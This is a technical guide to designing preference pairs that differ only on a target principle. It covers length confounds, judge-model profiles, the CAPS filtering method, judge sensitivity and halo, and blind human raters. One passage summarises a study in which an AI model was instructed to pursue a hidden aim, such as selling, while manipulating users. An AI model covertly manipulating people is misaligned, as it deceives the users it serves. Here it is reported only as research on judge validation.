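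Suppose Q is the advantage from quality, L is the advantage from length, and reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L. Then 70.3 = 50 + Q + L and 43.7 = 50 + Q − L, so L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the apparent preference for quality was associated with length. Yang and colleagues caution that this association isn't all bias, because a longer document may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have changed its quality in other ways.

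The size of the length gap seemed to matter less than which document was longer. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the document of higher intended quality 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. If the same holds for other kinds of text, shrinking the gap in every pair will help little as long as the response that follows the principle is always longer.

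Before the consultation, the designer can test a set of pairs for a consistent difference in length. The designer counts the words in each response and finds the share of pairs in which the response that follows the principle is longer, counting ties as half. This share is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response. If the response that follows the principle is longer in 140 of 200 pairs, the accuracy is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 76%. An accuracy of 30% is just as bad, because a model can learn to pick the shorter response.

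The same idea extends to several measurements at once. The designer shuffles the order within each pair and fits a logistic regression,

P(first response follows the principle) = σ(b₁ × difference in words + b₂ × difference in paragraphs + …)

on some of the prompts, then tests its accuracy on the others. Testing on new prompts matters because a regression with enough measurements can fit the quirks of the pairs that it has already seen. After the consultation, the designer can run both tests again with the preference labels in place of the intended ones, to see how well surface features predict what people chose.

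Length doesn't always predict preferences. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), the rule of picking the longer reply and two related rules agreed with the preference labels only 51.8% to 52.9% of the time. An earlier version of that paper examined 500 pairs and found that the rejected replies were longer on average, while the full test set showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. A small imbalance is hard to measure because even 400 pairs leave a margin of error of about five points either side of 50%.

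Two problems can remain even if length predicts which response follows the principle with only 50% accuracy. That response might be 100 words longer in half the pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest, in which case length still affects the individual votes. Or it might be longer for medical prompts and shorter for political ones, and a reward model could learn that pattern. Limiting the length difference within each pair addresses the first problem, and running the test separately for each topic can reveal the second.

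### Limits for each principle

Different principles need different limits, because some entail a difference in length. For "Be concise", picking the shorter response should be right nearly every time, so the limit should be on content instead. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) measures length and content separately. It defines a response's unique content as 1 − P, where P is BERTScore precision, an estimate of how much of that response's meaning the other response covers. The wordy response should have little unique content, since a high value suggests that the concise one left something out. The limit can't be zero, because phrases such as "the answer to your question is" will probably count as content to some extent.

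"Do not take political sides" doesn't require responses to differ in length. In the rent pair, the partisan response had 11 words and the balanced one had 15. Adding "and near their jobs" after "stay in their homes" makes the partisan response 15 words too. The word edit distance stays at six, but the Jaccard similarity drops from 10/16 to 10/19 because the new words appear in only one response. Matching length should take priority here, because there is evidence that length sways people's choices and little reason to think that vocabulary overlap itself does.

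The principle "Say when you are unsure" falls between the two, and a limit of six extra words leaves room for an explicit admission of doubt. The designer can also require the two responses to be identical once the admission is deleted, which excludes both "Check the jar" and "fifty". But the response that admits doubt will still be longer in every pair.

The limits might look like this:

| Principle | Limit within each pair | Accuracy of the length rule across the set |
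|---|---|---|
| Say when you are unsure | Six extra words; identical text once the admission is deleted | Near 100%, reported as an entailed difference |
| Be concise | No fact that appears in only one response | Near 100%, because brevity is the target |
| Do not take political sides | Word counts within 10% of each other | Between 45% and 55% |

These figures are only examples. To find realistic limits, the designer can ask two or three careful writers to produce a few pairs for each principle, then measure how small a gap they can achieve without losing the target attribute. The designer should set the limits before anyone measures the remaining pairs, because it is easy to choose a limit that the existing pairs happen to meet.

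## Attribute classifiers and language-model judges

None of the measurements so far can detect that "but I'm not certain" admits doubt or that "Check the jar" gives advice. For that, a designer needs a program that responds to meaning, commonly an attribute classifier or a judge model. An attribute classifier is a model trained to recognize one property from labelled examples, such as formal and informal sentences. It returns the probability that a new text has that property. A judge model is a general language model given the text and instructions such as "Rate the formality of this response from 1 to 10."

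A classifier takes little compute to run and normally gives the same text the same score every time. But it needs labelled examples, and its scores may be unreliable for texts unlike them. Few people have collected examples for a principle like "gives at least one consideration on each side", so for most public principles the designer will have to write instructions for a language-model judge.

### The attribute profile

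Before scoring anything, the designer lists the target attribute and the other attributes that might sway a choice, such as tone, formality, factual content, helpfulness and political slant. The judge scores both responses on each attribute. For attribute k, the difference is

D_k = s_k(B) − s_k(A)

where s_k is the judge's score. The full set of differences is the pair's attribute profile. For a clean pair, the profile has one large number, with small numbers elsewhere except where the principle entails a difference.

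The table gives invented profiles for the original pesto pair and the repaired one, which leaves out the advice about the jar.

| Attribute, scored from 1 to 10 | Original B minus A | Repaired B minus A | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission of doubt | +7 | +7 | At least +4 |
| Practical advice | +6 | 0 | 1 either way |
| Friendliness | +2 | +0.5 | 1 either way |
| Formality | −1 | −0.5 | 1 either way |
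| Factual content | 0 | 0 | 0.5 either way |
| Political slant | 0 | 0 | 0.5 either way |
| Helpfulness | +2 | +1 | None |

The original pair fails on advice and friendliness, and the repaired pair passes. The difference in helpfulness has no limit because helpfulness is a rating of the whole response. A judge may rate B as more helpful because B admits doubt, and the designer wouldn't want to remove that effect. But if helpfulness differs a lot while every other off-target difference is small, either the judge gives a lot of weight to the admission of doubt or the list is missing an attribute on which the responses differ.

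The judge should score each attribute in a separate request that doesn't mention the principle, since mentioning it may bias the judge toward finding it. Scoring the responses side by side probably makes small differences easier to notice, but their order can influence the judge, so the designer should repeat the comparison with the order reversed. A profile covers only the attributes on the list, so finding other differences requires asking people or a model an open question about how the responses differ.

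### Predictions fixed in advance

Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, set out three criteria that suit such a profile, although they were studying prompts. They analysed how people phrase requests for advice, found six underlying factors and then named them. One, "density", is roughly the number of requests per word, and another is how much users disclose about themselves. To test whether the names fit, they devised eight kinds of edit, each meant to change one factor. A language model applied these edits to real prompts, which gave 180 pairs of original and edited prompts. They gave the model only plain descriptions of what to change, not the statistics.

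For each edit, the team fixed three criteria before any of the edited prompts existed:

1. The target factor moves in the predicted direction.
2. No other factor moves further.
3. Movement in the other factors stays within a stated bound.

Twenty of the 24 criteria were met, and six of the eight edits worked. The clearest success came from padding prompts with filler, which lowered density by 2.12 points on a standardised scale and changed self-disclosure by only 0.11.

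The two failures had different causes. In one, the edit added short requirements to a prompt to make it denser. Density is the ratio of requests to words, and the edit added both, so the score rose by only 0.22. Baek and colleagues call this an invalid test. They registered the padding edit and a compressing edit in a second round, so two of the eight sets of predictions came after a failure.

The other failed edit hedged every requirement, which should have raised a factor the team had named for soft or unsettled constraints. The factor fell by 0.79 instead. Other measurements confirmed that the requirements had become vaguer, so the edit had worked and the factor's name was wrong. Making every requirement precise also lowered the factor, and a measure of softness couldn't fall after both edits. The team now thinks the factor measures the mix of precise and vague requirements within a prompt,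 but they haven't tested this.

This experiment tested labels for factors in prompts rather than comparing two responses, but its criteria also apply to response pairs. For the pesto pair, the doubt score should rise from A to B, no other score should change by more, and every incidental difference should stay within its bound. The same kinds of failure can also occur. If B scores no higher than A on doubt, B's hedge may be too faint, or the judge's "doubt" score may measure something else, and the designer needs human readers to find out which.

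The second criterion needs a common scale, because a point of friendliness isn't equal to a point of doubt. One solution is to divide each difference by the standard deviation of that attribute's scores across many ordinary responses. If the standard deviation is 2 for doubt and 1 for friendliness, the original pesto pair differs by 3.5 standard deviations in doubt and 2 in friendliness. The pair meets the second criterion even though B is much friendlier than A, so the third criterion matters most for response pairs.

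The bound also has to be larger than the judge's inconsistency. When Baek and colleagues reran the same model on the same 180 prompts, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, the average change in a factor's score was between 0.029 and 0.135. A designer can estimate this inconsistency by scoring a sample of responses twice.

### CAPS

A profile shows which attributes differ but not which of them made one response seem better. Wang and colleagues try to connect the differences to the preference with Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis (CAPS), a five-step method that builds preference data from a written criterion such as "cite primary sources".

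1. A language model writes prompts for which the criterion should matter, usually ten per criterion. Several models then write a total of 20 responses to each prompt.
2. A rubric judge sees the criterion and scores from 1 to 10 how well each response meets it. A blind judge doesn't see the criterion and scores the response's overall quality on the same scale. Each judge scores three times, and the software keeps the median.
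3. The activation test decides whether to keep the prompt. The software puts responses that the rubric judge scored above 7 in one group and those below 7 in another, then compares the groups on the *blind* judge's scores.
4. The attribution ratio decides whether to keep a particular pair, with one response from each group.
5. The software ranks the surviving pairs and keeps at most five per prompt.

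The activation test uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean quality when the criterion is met − mean quality when it isn't) / s

If the two averages are 8 and 7 and s is 0.8, d is 1.25. CAPS keeps a prompt if d is between 0.5 and 2.0. A smaller value suggests that the criterion hardly affects quality on that prompt, or that other variation hides its effect. A larger value may mean that the difference is trivially obvious, as when one answer is in the wrong language. It can also be an artefact of a very small s. If the scores are 7, 7, 7 in one group and 6, 6, 6 in the other, s is zero and d is infinite, although the averages differ by only one point.

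For the attribution ratio, let ΔA be the gap between the two responses on the rubric judge's scores and ΔB the gap on the blind judge's scores. Then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

AR = ΔA / max(ΔA, ΔB)

CAPS drops pairs with a ratio below 0.6. For example, if the gap on the criterion (ΔA) is 2 and the gap in quality (ΔB) is 5, the ratio is 0.4, and CAPS drops the pair because the responses differ much more in quality than on the criterion. ΔA must also be positive, and ΔB must be between 1 and 5. The last step ranks pairs by the ratio multiplied by ΔB.

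Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the resulting pairs and then removed parts of the method one after another. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and PLawBench tests how well it does Chinese legal work. The IFBench results here use its strict scoring.

| Training data | IFBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 25.67 | 41.29 |
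| Full CAPS | 35.00 | 47.89 |
| Ratio used as a cut-off but not for ranking | 33.00 | 46.95 |
| No ratio | 31.33 | 46.65 |
| No ratio and no activation test | 28.67 | 46.21 |

The scores fall at every step on both tests, but each figure comes from a single training run. The IFBench scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a test of 300 questions and a standard error of about 2.7 points per score, roughly the size of each step. The total IFBench drop of 6.33 points is better evidence than any one step, while the total drop on PLawBench is only 1.68 points.

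Using both judges also worked better than using either one alone. Choosing pairs with only the blind judge gave 31.67 on IFBench, choosing with only the rubric judge gave 31.00, and choosing at random gave 29.67. These results support using CAPS to select useful training data, but they don't show that its pairs isolate the criterion, because a model can improve on IFBench for many reasons.

### What the attribution ratio misses

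The problems below come from working through the formula and the filters, not from Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The ratio compares the sizes of two gaps but doesn't show what caused either. Suppose ΔA and ΔB are both 4. The ratio is 1, its best value, even if the blind judge preferred the second response entirely for its length. Every pair in which ΔA is at least as large as ΔB gets a ratio of 1. In the original pesto pair, the rubric judge might put B seven points ahead for admitting doubt, and the blind judge might put it one point ahead for "Check the jar". The ratio would be 1, although the doubt contributed nothing to the judged quality.

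One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. The prompt asks for several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the criterion calls for multiple varied alternatives. The preferred response offers about ten phrases, and the other offers five near-duplicates. The gaps are 4 and 1, so the ratio is 1, and Wang and colleagues attribute the preference to variety. But five varied phrases would also have met the criterion, and the blind judge may have preferred the first response because its list was longer.

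The ratio also doesn't reflect any difference that leaves the blind judge's score unchanged. For example, two responses about rent caps could differ in political slant but get the same quality score. Participants in a consultation may care a lot about the slant, which would then affect their votes but not ΔB.

The most serious problem for public principles is that CAPS requires both gaps to be positive, so it discards any pair in which following the criterion lowers the judged quality. Suppose the blind judge favors confident answers, giving responses that admit doubt an average of 7 and the rest an average of 8. With s at 0.8, d is −1.25, and the whole prompt fails the activation test. If every prompt fails, CAPS drops the criterion. A principle that most participants endorsed could therefore be dropped because a language model gave lower scores to responses that follow it. A consultation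 has most to add in these cases, where the public's preferences differ from the judge's scores.

A designer can keep the two judges, drop this requirement, and record the sign of ΔB with each pair instead. Any filter changes which pairs remain, and the treatment of failed pairs has to account for that. Filtering on this scale is also impractical for most consultations, since the medical version of CAPS used about 5.4 million judge calls to produce roughly 2,000 pairs.

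### Whether judges notice one change

Profiles and ratios both depend on the judge noticing a small change in the text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this by having seven judge models grade whether sentences making scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits to the sentences made the claim stronger or broader, for example by removing a hedge, and others changed only the formatting, register or word order. Three people labelled every edit, and the researchers kept those that a majority confirmed had the intended effect.

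They report two numbers for each judge:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same
R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

Neither S nor R is very informative alone, because a judge gets a perfect S and an R of zero if it gives every text the same verdict, and the reverse if it changes its verdict after every edit. The researchers therefore set each judge's threshold so that S was at least 90%, then compared R. On average, S was 94.5% and R was 31.9%.

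| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| New formatting | 2.9% |
| New register | 5.3% |
| New word order | 8.4% |
| Hedge removed | 21.0% |
| Intensifier added | 23.5% |
| Condition removed | 37.9% |
| Quantifier strengthened | 44.5% |

The figure for hedges is a reason for caution when checking a pair about doubt, but a judge may do better at that task. Chen and colleagues asked whether a claim overreached, which is harder to judge than whether a response expresses doubt. "I'm not certain" is also easier to spot than a missing "may". And the judges were mostly small or inexpensive models. The choice of judge matters a great deal, since R ranged from 9.3% for the worst, Llama 4 Scout, to 56.1% for the best, Claude Haiku 4.5.

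Low sensitivity is a bigger problem in a confound check than in a target check, because a judge that misses an off-target difference will score it as zero and the bad pair will pass. When a judge misses the target attribute, it will reject a good pair, and the designer will look at that pair again.

One of the study's supposedly harmless edits padded sentences with phrases such as "in practice" and "as is often observed". In the first batch, 67.4% of the 46 padded or elaborated sentences now claimed something different, according to a majority of annotators. The researchers rewrote the editing model's instructions three times, but the problem persisted. A program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list reduced the figure to 10.9%. Anyone who asks a model to lengthen response A until it matches B should expect the same problem and check the added words for claims.

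### Halo and shared errors

A judge may detect a change but record it under the wrong attribute. Researchers who study ratings use the term halo for the way an opinion about one trait spreads to the scores for others. If response B is friendlier, a judge may also rate it as more accurate, so the profile will show two differences when the text has only one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of judge models, reports that these models often conflate dimensions such as fluency and relevance, and frequently apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions.

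Human raters show halo too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared judge models with people who had scored the same two sets of essays trait by trait. It calculated "residual halo", which measures how much a rater's scores for separate traits move together beyond what a statistical model of the ratings accounts for. The median for the judges was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. However, the human figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers fitted the statistical model to human ratings alone, so there is no general level of halo for a designer to subtract.

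Testing for halo directly is easier. The designer adds a friendly phrase to a set of responses, leaves the facts alone and checks whether the scores for factual content rise. However, it is reasonable for a change in one attribute to have some effect on the score for another. Readers take an admission of doubt as a sign that an answer may be wrong, so a judge that gives such an answer a lower accuracy score may be predicting their reaction correctly.

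Adding a second judge model is of limited help because judges often disagree. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges decided whether answers from three AI research tools met individual criteria, and they agreed in 75% to 83% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.40 to 0.65. It was highest for the weakest tool, probably because that tool's failures were obvious. Judges will probably agree less about a well-made pair, since its two responses are nearly identical. Agreement also varies by attribute. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), which covers 87 attributes, consensus among judges was 0.88 for politeness, 0.87 for confidence and 0.73 for readability.

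Judges can all agree and still be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes 23 cases in which human raters decided that a response didn't meet a criterion, sometimes because the response contradicted itself. No judge agreed with the raters in more than 34.8% of these cases, so a majority vote among such judges would mostly have gone against the raters.

CAPS is vulnerable to this problem because both of its judges are the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different instructions. Wang and colleagues tried three other models as the blind judge on 50 pairs, and the rankings correlated with the originals at 0.83 to 0.84. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the judges are independent, since all four models could favor long answers. Chen and colleagues took the useful precaution of using different model families to write, verify and judge the edits.

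### Validating the judge

Researchers often validate a judge on very little data. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people talked to an AI assistant that, in some conditions, had a hidden aim such as selling something. The researchers used a judge model to confirm that the assistant had pursued its aim (a target check). Two people rated 17 conversations for comparison, and the judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at r = 0.57. If the comparison used those 17 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.82, so the judge could be nearly useless or good.

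A correlation also doesn't reflect differences in scale. On a five-point scale for pursuit of the hidden aim, the human ratings averaged 4.54 when the assistant had been told to manipulate and 1.42 when it hadn't. The judge's ratings averaged 2.17 and 1.17. Both differences are in the expected direction, as Shen and colleagues point out, but the judge's is only about a third as large. If a judge compressed friendliness ratings as much, a limit of one point on its scale would allow a difference that people would rate as about three points.

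Testing the judge against a public set of preference labels uses far more data, but it may measure the wrong skill. Chen and colleagues trained a simple program on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, depending on the set, with the highest figure for human votes in MT-Bench, a popular set. Another set, RewardBench, was designed to remove the advantage of long answers by keeping the preferred responses no longer than the others. As a result, the shorter response is the right choice in 59.7% of pairs.

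Chen and colleagues therefore propose subtracting the surface program's agreement with the labels from people's agreement with them. They call the difference "validation power". If people agree with 80% of the labels and the surface program with 67%, only the gap of 13 percentage points can provide evidence that a judge detects more than surface features.

For a consultation, the best test data are pairs like those the judge will check. The designer can take 50 ordinary responses and make one deliberate change to each, such as a friendlier opening, then have people confirm that the change is noticeable and affects nothing else. The judge's score for friendliness should rise, and its scores for doubt, advice and factual content should stay within their limits. If the judge detects 45 of the 50 changes, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 96%. The designer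 repeats the test for each attribute on the list and has human readers check any attribute on which the judge does badly.

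## Asking independent people what differs

To find differences that an attribute profile leaves out, the designer can show the two responses to people who didn't write them and ask what differs, without mentioning the principle. A rater who doesn't know the principle is called a blind rater, and a language model can also be one.

Some differences are hard to anticipate. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used software to search seven preference datasets for recurring differences between responses, without a preset list. In Community Alignment, the Meta dataset, it found that some responses put more emphasis on sustainability and eco-friendly options. With length held constant, a response with more of this emphasis than its rival had a predicted chance of winning that was 34 percentage points lower. Few designers would have listed sustainability next to friendliness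 and formality, but someone who read a few of these pairs side by side would probably have mentioned it.

The reason for the difference is a separate question. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators disliked environmentalism, since three-quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Judging by examples, the remarks about sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked.

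### Listing, matching and marking

In the most open-ended task, each rater sees the prompt and the two responses in random order and lists every difference. A person who doesn't know the principle then groups the answers, so that "it tells you to check the jar" and "it gives you something to do" both count as advice. The pair passes if at least four of five raters name the target attribute in their own words and nobody names an incidental difference that exceeds its bound. If even one rater names such a difference, the designer should re-examine the pair.

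The obvious objection is that people who are asked for differences will find some, however trivial. The designer can measure this tendency with control pairs that differ only in word order, such as "Opened pesto keeps for five days in the fridge" and "In the fridge, opened pesto keeps for five days." Suppose 10% of raters call one particular version friendlier there, while 40% call response B friendlier in the real pair. The usual correction for chance is

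agreement beyond chance = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

which gives (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 0.33. Cohen's kappa has the same form, with the expected figure calculated from how often each rater gives each answer. Raters can also say whether each difference would matter to them, which helps the designer decide what to fix first.

In a matching task, raters see a set of principles and choose the one that separates the responses. For the pesto pair, the set might be "Say when you are unsure", "Give practical advice", "Be friendly", "Be concise" and "Do not take political sides". A rater who guesses has a 20% chance of being right, and the chance that at least four out of five guessing raters are right is 0.7%, so four correct answers out of five is a reasonable pass mark. If 80% of raters are right, their chance-corrected agreement with the intended answer is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1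 − 0.2) = 0.75.

The designer should choose the wrong answers in the set as carefully as the right one. If they were all about violence or privacy, even the original pesto pair would pass, because nothing on the list would describe its advice about the jar. Raters who can choose only one principle will choose the most obvious, so the designer should then ask them whether any other principle on the list also separates the responses. Most raters should say no, unless the other principle describes an entailed difference.

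Raw agreement can be very misleading when a principle rarely applies. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, two language models agreed 83% of the time on whether a principle applied to a pair, compared with 87% for one model run twice. But if each of two models marks a principle as applying to one pair in ten, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Many of the principles in that study applied to very few pairs, so much of the 83% agreement could be due to chance.

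In a marking task, raters highlight the words in either response that make the difference. For the repaired pesto pair, nearly all the marks should fall on "but I'm not certain". In the original response B, one rater might mark those four words and another might mark "I'm not certain. Check the jar." They agree on 13 of the 17 words (76%), but chance alone would give 58% because most words go unmarked, so kappa is only 0.44. The designer can see from the marks that the raters disagree because the second one included the advice.

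Marking also helps when people interpret a principle differently. In the pair about rent caps, a voter who wants to see both sides will mark "but it could discourage building", and a voter who wants the response to give no verdict will mark "Yes" in the other response. Marks are less useful for a difference such as warmth, which can be spread over the whole text.

### How many raters

If 30% of people would notice a difference and write it down, the chance that none of five raters mentions it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The chance that at least one does is therefore 83%. For a difference that 10% would report, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. In general, n raters catch a difference that a share p of people would report with probability

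1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of people who would report it | Chance that five raters catch it | Raters needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 30% | 83% | 9 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |

These figures assume the designer acts on a single mention. If the designer ignores a difference until two raters have named it, five raters catch the 30% difference 47% of the time and the 10% difference 8% of the time. Requiring two mentions would remove some trivial complaints, but control pairs do that while missing fewer real differences.

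Hiring 29 raters for every pair is impractical, and a training set doesn't need that many. If the same difference runs through 40 pairs and five people read each pair, there are 200 chances to report it, so a difference that 10% of readers would report gets about 20 mentions. Five raters per pair are therefore enough to find the consistent differences that a reward model is most likely to learn, though they will miss many differences that occur in only one pair.

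The formula also assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people whose votes will count. Landlords may easily notice a slant in a response about rent that tenants don't see, so five tenants could all miss it even if 30% of the public would notice it. The designer should recruit raters from the same population as the consultation's participants rather than from the office.

A deeper problem is that people report what stands out to them, which may not be what influences their choice. Extra length can make an answer seem more thorough to someone who never thinks about length. Movva and colleagues have some relevant evidence from Community Alignment, which includes annotators' written reasons for their choices. For 5,000 pairs, they asked a language model whether the annotator's reason matched any of the four or so differences that their software had found in that pair. It did in 60.4%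 of cases, compared with 33.3% for four differences picked at random from those absent from the pair, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.41.

The reasons people give often refer to real differences between the responses, but this doesn't show that those differences caused their choices. Movva and colleagues make no causal claim about the features they found. To learn whether a difference affects people's choices or ratings, the designer has to remove it and see whether those change.

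### Edits that people have checked

The best-documented attempt to change one property of a text and have other people verify the result is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit was meant to change what a review said about one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise), for example by making the food sound bad or removing any opinion of it, and to leave everything else alone. The originals and edited versions together came to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled an aspect of a text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars.

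In 99% of cases, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal of the edit. This shows that ordinary people asked to "change this and nothing else" can make the intended change, though it doesn't show whether they left everything else the same.

It is less certain that the other aspects stayed the same. The 99% covers only the aspect that the worker set out to change, and the paper's account of the dataset gives no matching rate for aspects that should have stayed the same. The labels needed to calculate one have gaps, with 14,065 texts labeled for food but only 9,541 for noise. Abraham and colleagues handle unintended changes by defining an edit pair as two versions of the same review whose labels differ on only one aspect. This excludes pairs with a recorded change in another aspect, but it doesn't show how many edits had unintended changes.

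A filter that checks four aspects also can't detect differences outside them. One of the paper's sample pairs is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The dataset lists this as a difference in ambiance, because three of five workers labelled the ambiance negative in the first text and three of five labelled it unknown in the second. The majority star rating goes from one to five. On average, changing ambiance from negative to unknown raises the rating by only 0.91 stars, so most of the increase presumably comes from the change in overall opinion, which isn't one of the four aspects. Anyone asked an open question about how the two texts differ would have said that one customer hated the place and the other loved it.

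For 176 combinations of a review and a goal, the dataset has two separate edits. Most of these pairs differ by no more than one star in their majority rating, so the choice of editor usually made a modest difference. A designer can use the same arrangement to separate incidental off-target differences from those that may follow from the intended principle. Two writers independently write a response B for the same response A, and blind raters list how each version differs from A. If raters call only one writer's version friendlier, friendliness is incidental. A difference that appears in both versions may follow from the principle, or the writers may share a habit.

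The raters should be different people from the writers. In CEBaB, workers accidentally labelled their own edits 642 times, and dropping those workers' labels changed the majority in only 24 cases. But one vote in five rarely decides a majority, so this result is not a good reason to let writers check their own pairs.

### Language models as blind raters

Paying five people to read each of several thousand pairs is expensive, so researchers often use a language model instead. Huang and Goyal, whose DCRM formula gives a higher score when a small edit brings a large gain in quality, gave GPT-4o-mini 200 random pairs from each of their datasets. They asked it for the three most prominent differences between the responses, without revealing which one was preferred. The model saw each pair in both orders. It chose from 11 features that Huang and Goyal considered relevant, such as helpfulness and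 truthfulness, and 21 they considered irrelevant, such as humour and politeness. If none of these explained the difference, it could propose a new one.

The table gives the share of named differences that were relevant, and the share that were relevant and favoured the preferred response. The last two columns compare each model's answers before and after training on the dataset, and give the share of named differences that were relevant and favoured the answer given after training.

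| Source of the two responses | Relevant (%) | Relevant and in the right direction (%) | Llama 2 after training (%) | Llama 3.2 after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, twice | 63.8 | 41.8 | 29.8 | – |
| Llama 3.2, twice | 64.7 | 43.3 | – | 37.5 |
| Gemma 2, twice | 56.4 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 37.6 |
| Mistral, twice | 62.8 | 37.8 | 29.2 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 2 and Mistral, better answer preferred | 61.8 | 39.9 | 28.7 | 34.2 |
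| Gemma 2 and Mistral, Gemma 2 always preferred | 62.5 | 36.3 | 18.8 | 23.3 |

In every dataset, more than a third of the prominent differences were irrelevant. The datasets are hard to rank because each figure for the training pairs is based on about 600 named differences, which gives a margin of error of roughly four points either side, and most of the gaps between rows are smaller than that. The results after training are clearer. Both Llama models learned much less of what Huang and Goyal wanted when Gemma 2's answer was always labelled as the preferred one, regardless of which answer was better.

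An early experiment suggests that Llama 2 learned to use emojis instead. Gemma 2 used more emojis, bold type and bullet points than Mistral. After Llama 2 trained on pairs that always favoured Gemma 2, five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most in its answers were parts of emojis. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, but its answers had also become shorter, and its length-adjusted win rate rose slightly.

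A designer needs to change two things about this method before using it on public principles. Huang and Goyal put "certainty" on the irrelevant list and "verbosity" on the relevant one. That suits a general chat dataset, but it would treat the admission of doubt in the pesto pair as irrelevant, so the designer has to sort the features again for each principle. The designer should also let the model name fewer than three differences, because a model that must name three will do so even if there is only one.

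Movva and colleagues' software works without the list. It converts each response into an embedding and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represents each result as a combination of about four of the 32 features it has learned from the whole dataset. For each feature, a language model reads five strong examples and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". This requires no preference labels, so a designer could do it before the consultation. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, the method found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as an earlier one that relied on prompting a language model. But they note that embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so the software could easily miss the change from "five" days to "fifty".

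How the responses are produced strongly affects what such software finds. The people who wrote prompts for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instructions, but PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses differed more in content, and came from one model that the team had prompted to give responses with diverse values. If several people or models write a consultation's response pairs, the designer should expect more incidental differences in style.

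A language model will describe a feature whether or not the description is accurate, so Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, tested each description on 100 pairs that had not been used to write it. A second model read the description and decided which response in each pair fitted it better. The description passed if these decisions matched the feature's values more closely than chance would explain. Eighteen of 32 descriptions passed when the features came from a sparse autoencoder, compared with only four when they came from principal component analysis, an older statistical technique. The autoencoder learned from 27,734 pairs, far more than most consultations will produce.

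The same kind of test works for a human rater's description. Suppose one rater says that the responses that follow the principle are friendlier. The designer gives 30 new pairs to another person, who doesn't know which responses follow the principle, and asks which response in each pair is friendlier. Someone who was guessing would pick the response that follows the principle in 20 or more pairs only about 5% of the time. If the person picks it that often, the first rater is probably right.

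Wedgwood and colleagues also found, in a study of three language models' choices, that the features that best predicted preferences were the hardest to describe. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, features learned with the help of those choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, while features learned without them scored 0.61 to 0.67. But at most six of the 32 features learned with the help of the choices had a description that passed. If people's choices are similar, any list of differences will omit some of what influences them, however carefully raters compile it.

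### Recovering the principle from the labels

The most demanding test is to give someone 20 pairs built for one principle, with the response that follows it marked as preferred, and ask what rule produced the labels. If the pairs isolate the principle, the answer should be something like "prefer the response that admits doubt". But if every response that admits doubt also ends by advising the reader to check something, "prefer the response that tells you to check something" fits the labels equally well.

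*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) automates a version of this task by compressing a preference dataset into a short list of principles. It suggests that such lists may help identify undesirable annotator biases. A language model is given labelled pairs and proposes principles that would justify the labels. A model then predicts the labels of pairs from the chosen principles, and its accuracy shows how much of the labelling the principles explain.

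Recovered principles explain rather little of ordinary preference data. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* tried the method with six sets of models on three datasets, using up to 30 principles at a time. The models correctly predicted 64.5% of the labels on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Labels in these datasets reflect many people's reasons at once, so a short list of principles was unlikely to reproduce them all. The method should do far better on pairs written for a single principle, and a rule recovered from 20 such pairs should predict nearly all the intended labels in the next 20.

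But different rules can predict the same labels, so accurate prediction isn't enough. In the same study, different models derived different principles from the same data and predicted the labels about equally well. The designer should therefore ask several people for rules and count how many intended labels each rule gets right. A rule unrelated to the labels will get about 10 of 20 right, and will get 15 or more right only 2% of the time. If "prefer the response that gives advice" gets 18 of 20, only two pairs distinguish it from the real principle, and the set needs more pairs like those two. "Prefer the longer response" may get all 20 when the principle is about admitting doubt, but the designer has already recorded the difference in length as entailed by the principle.

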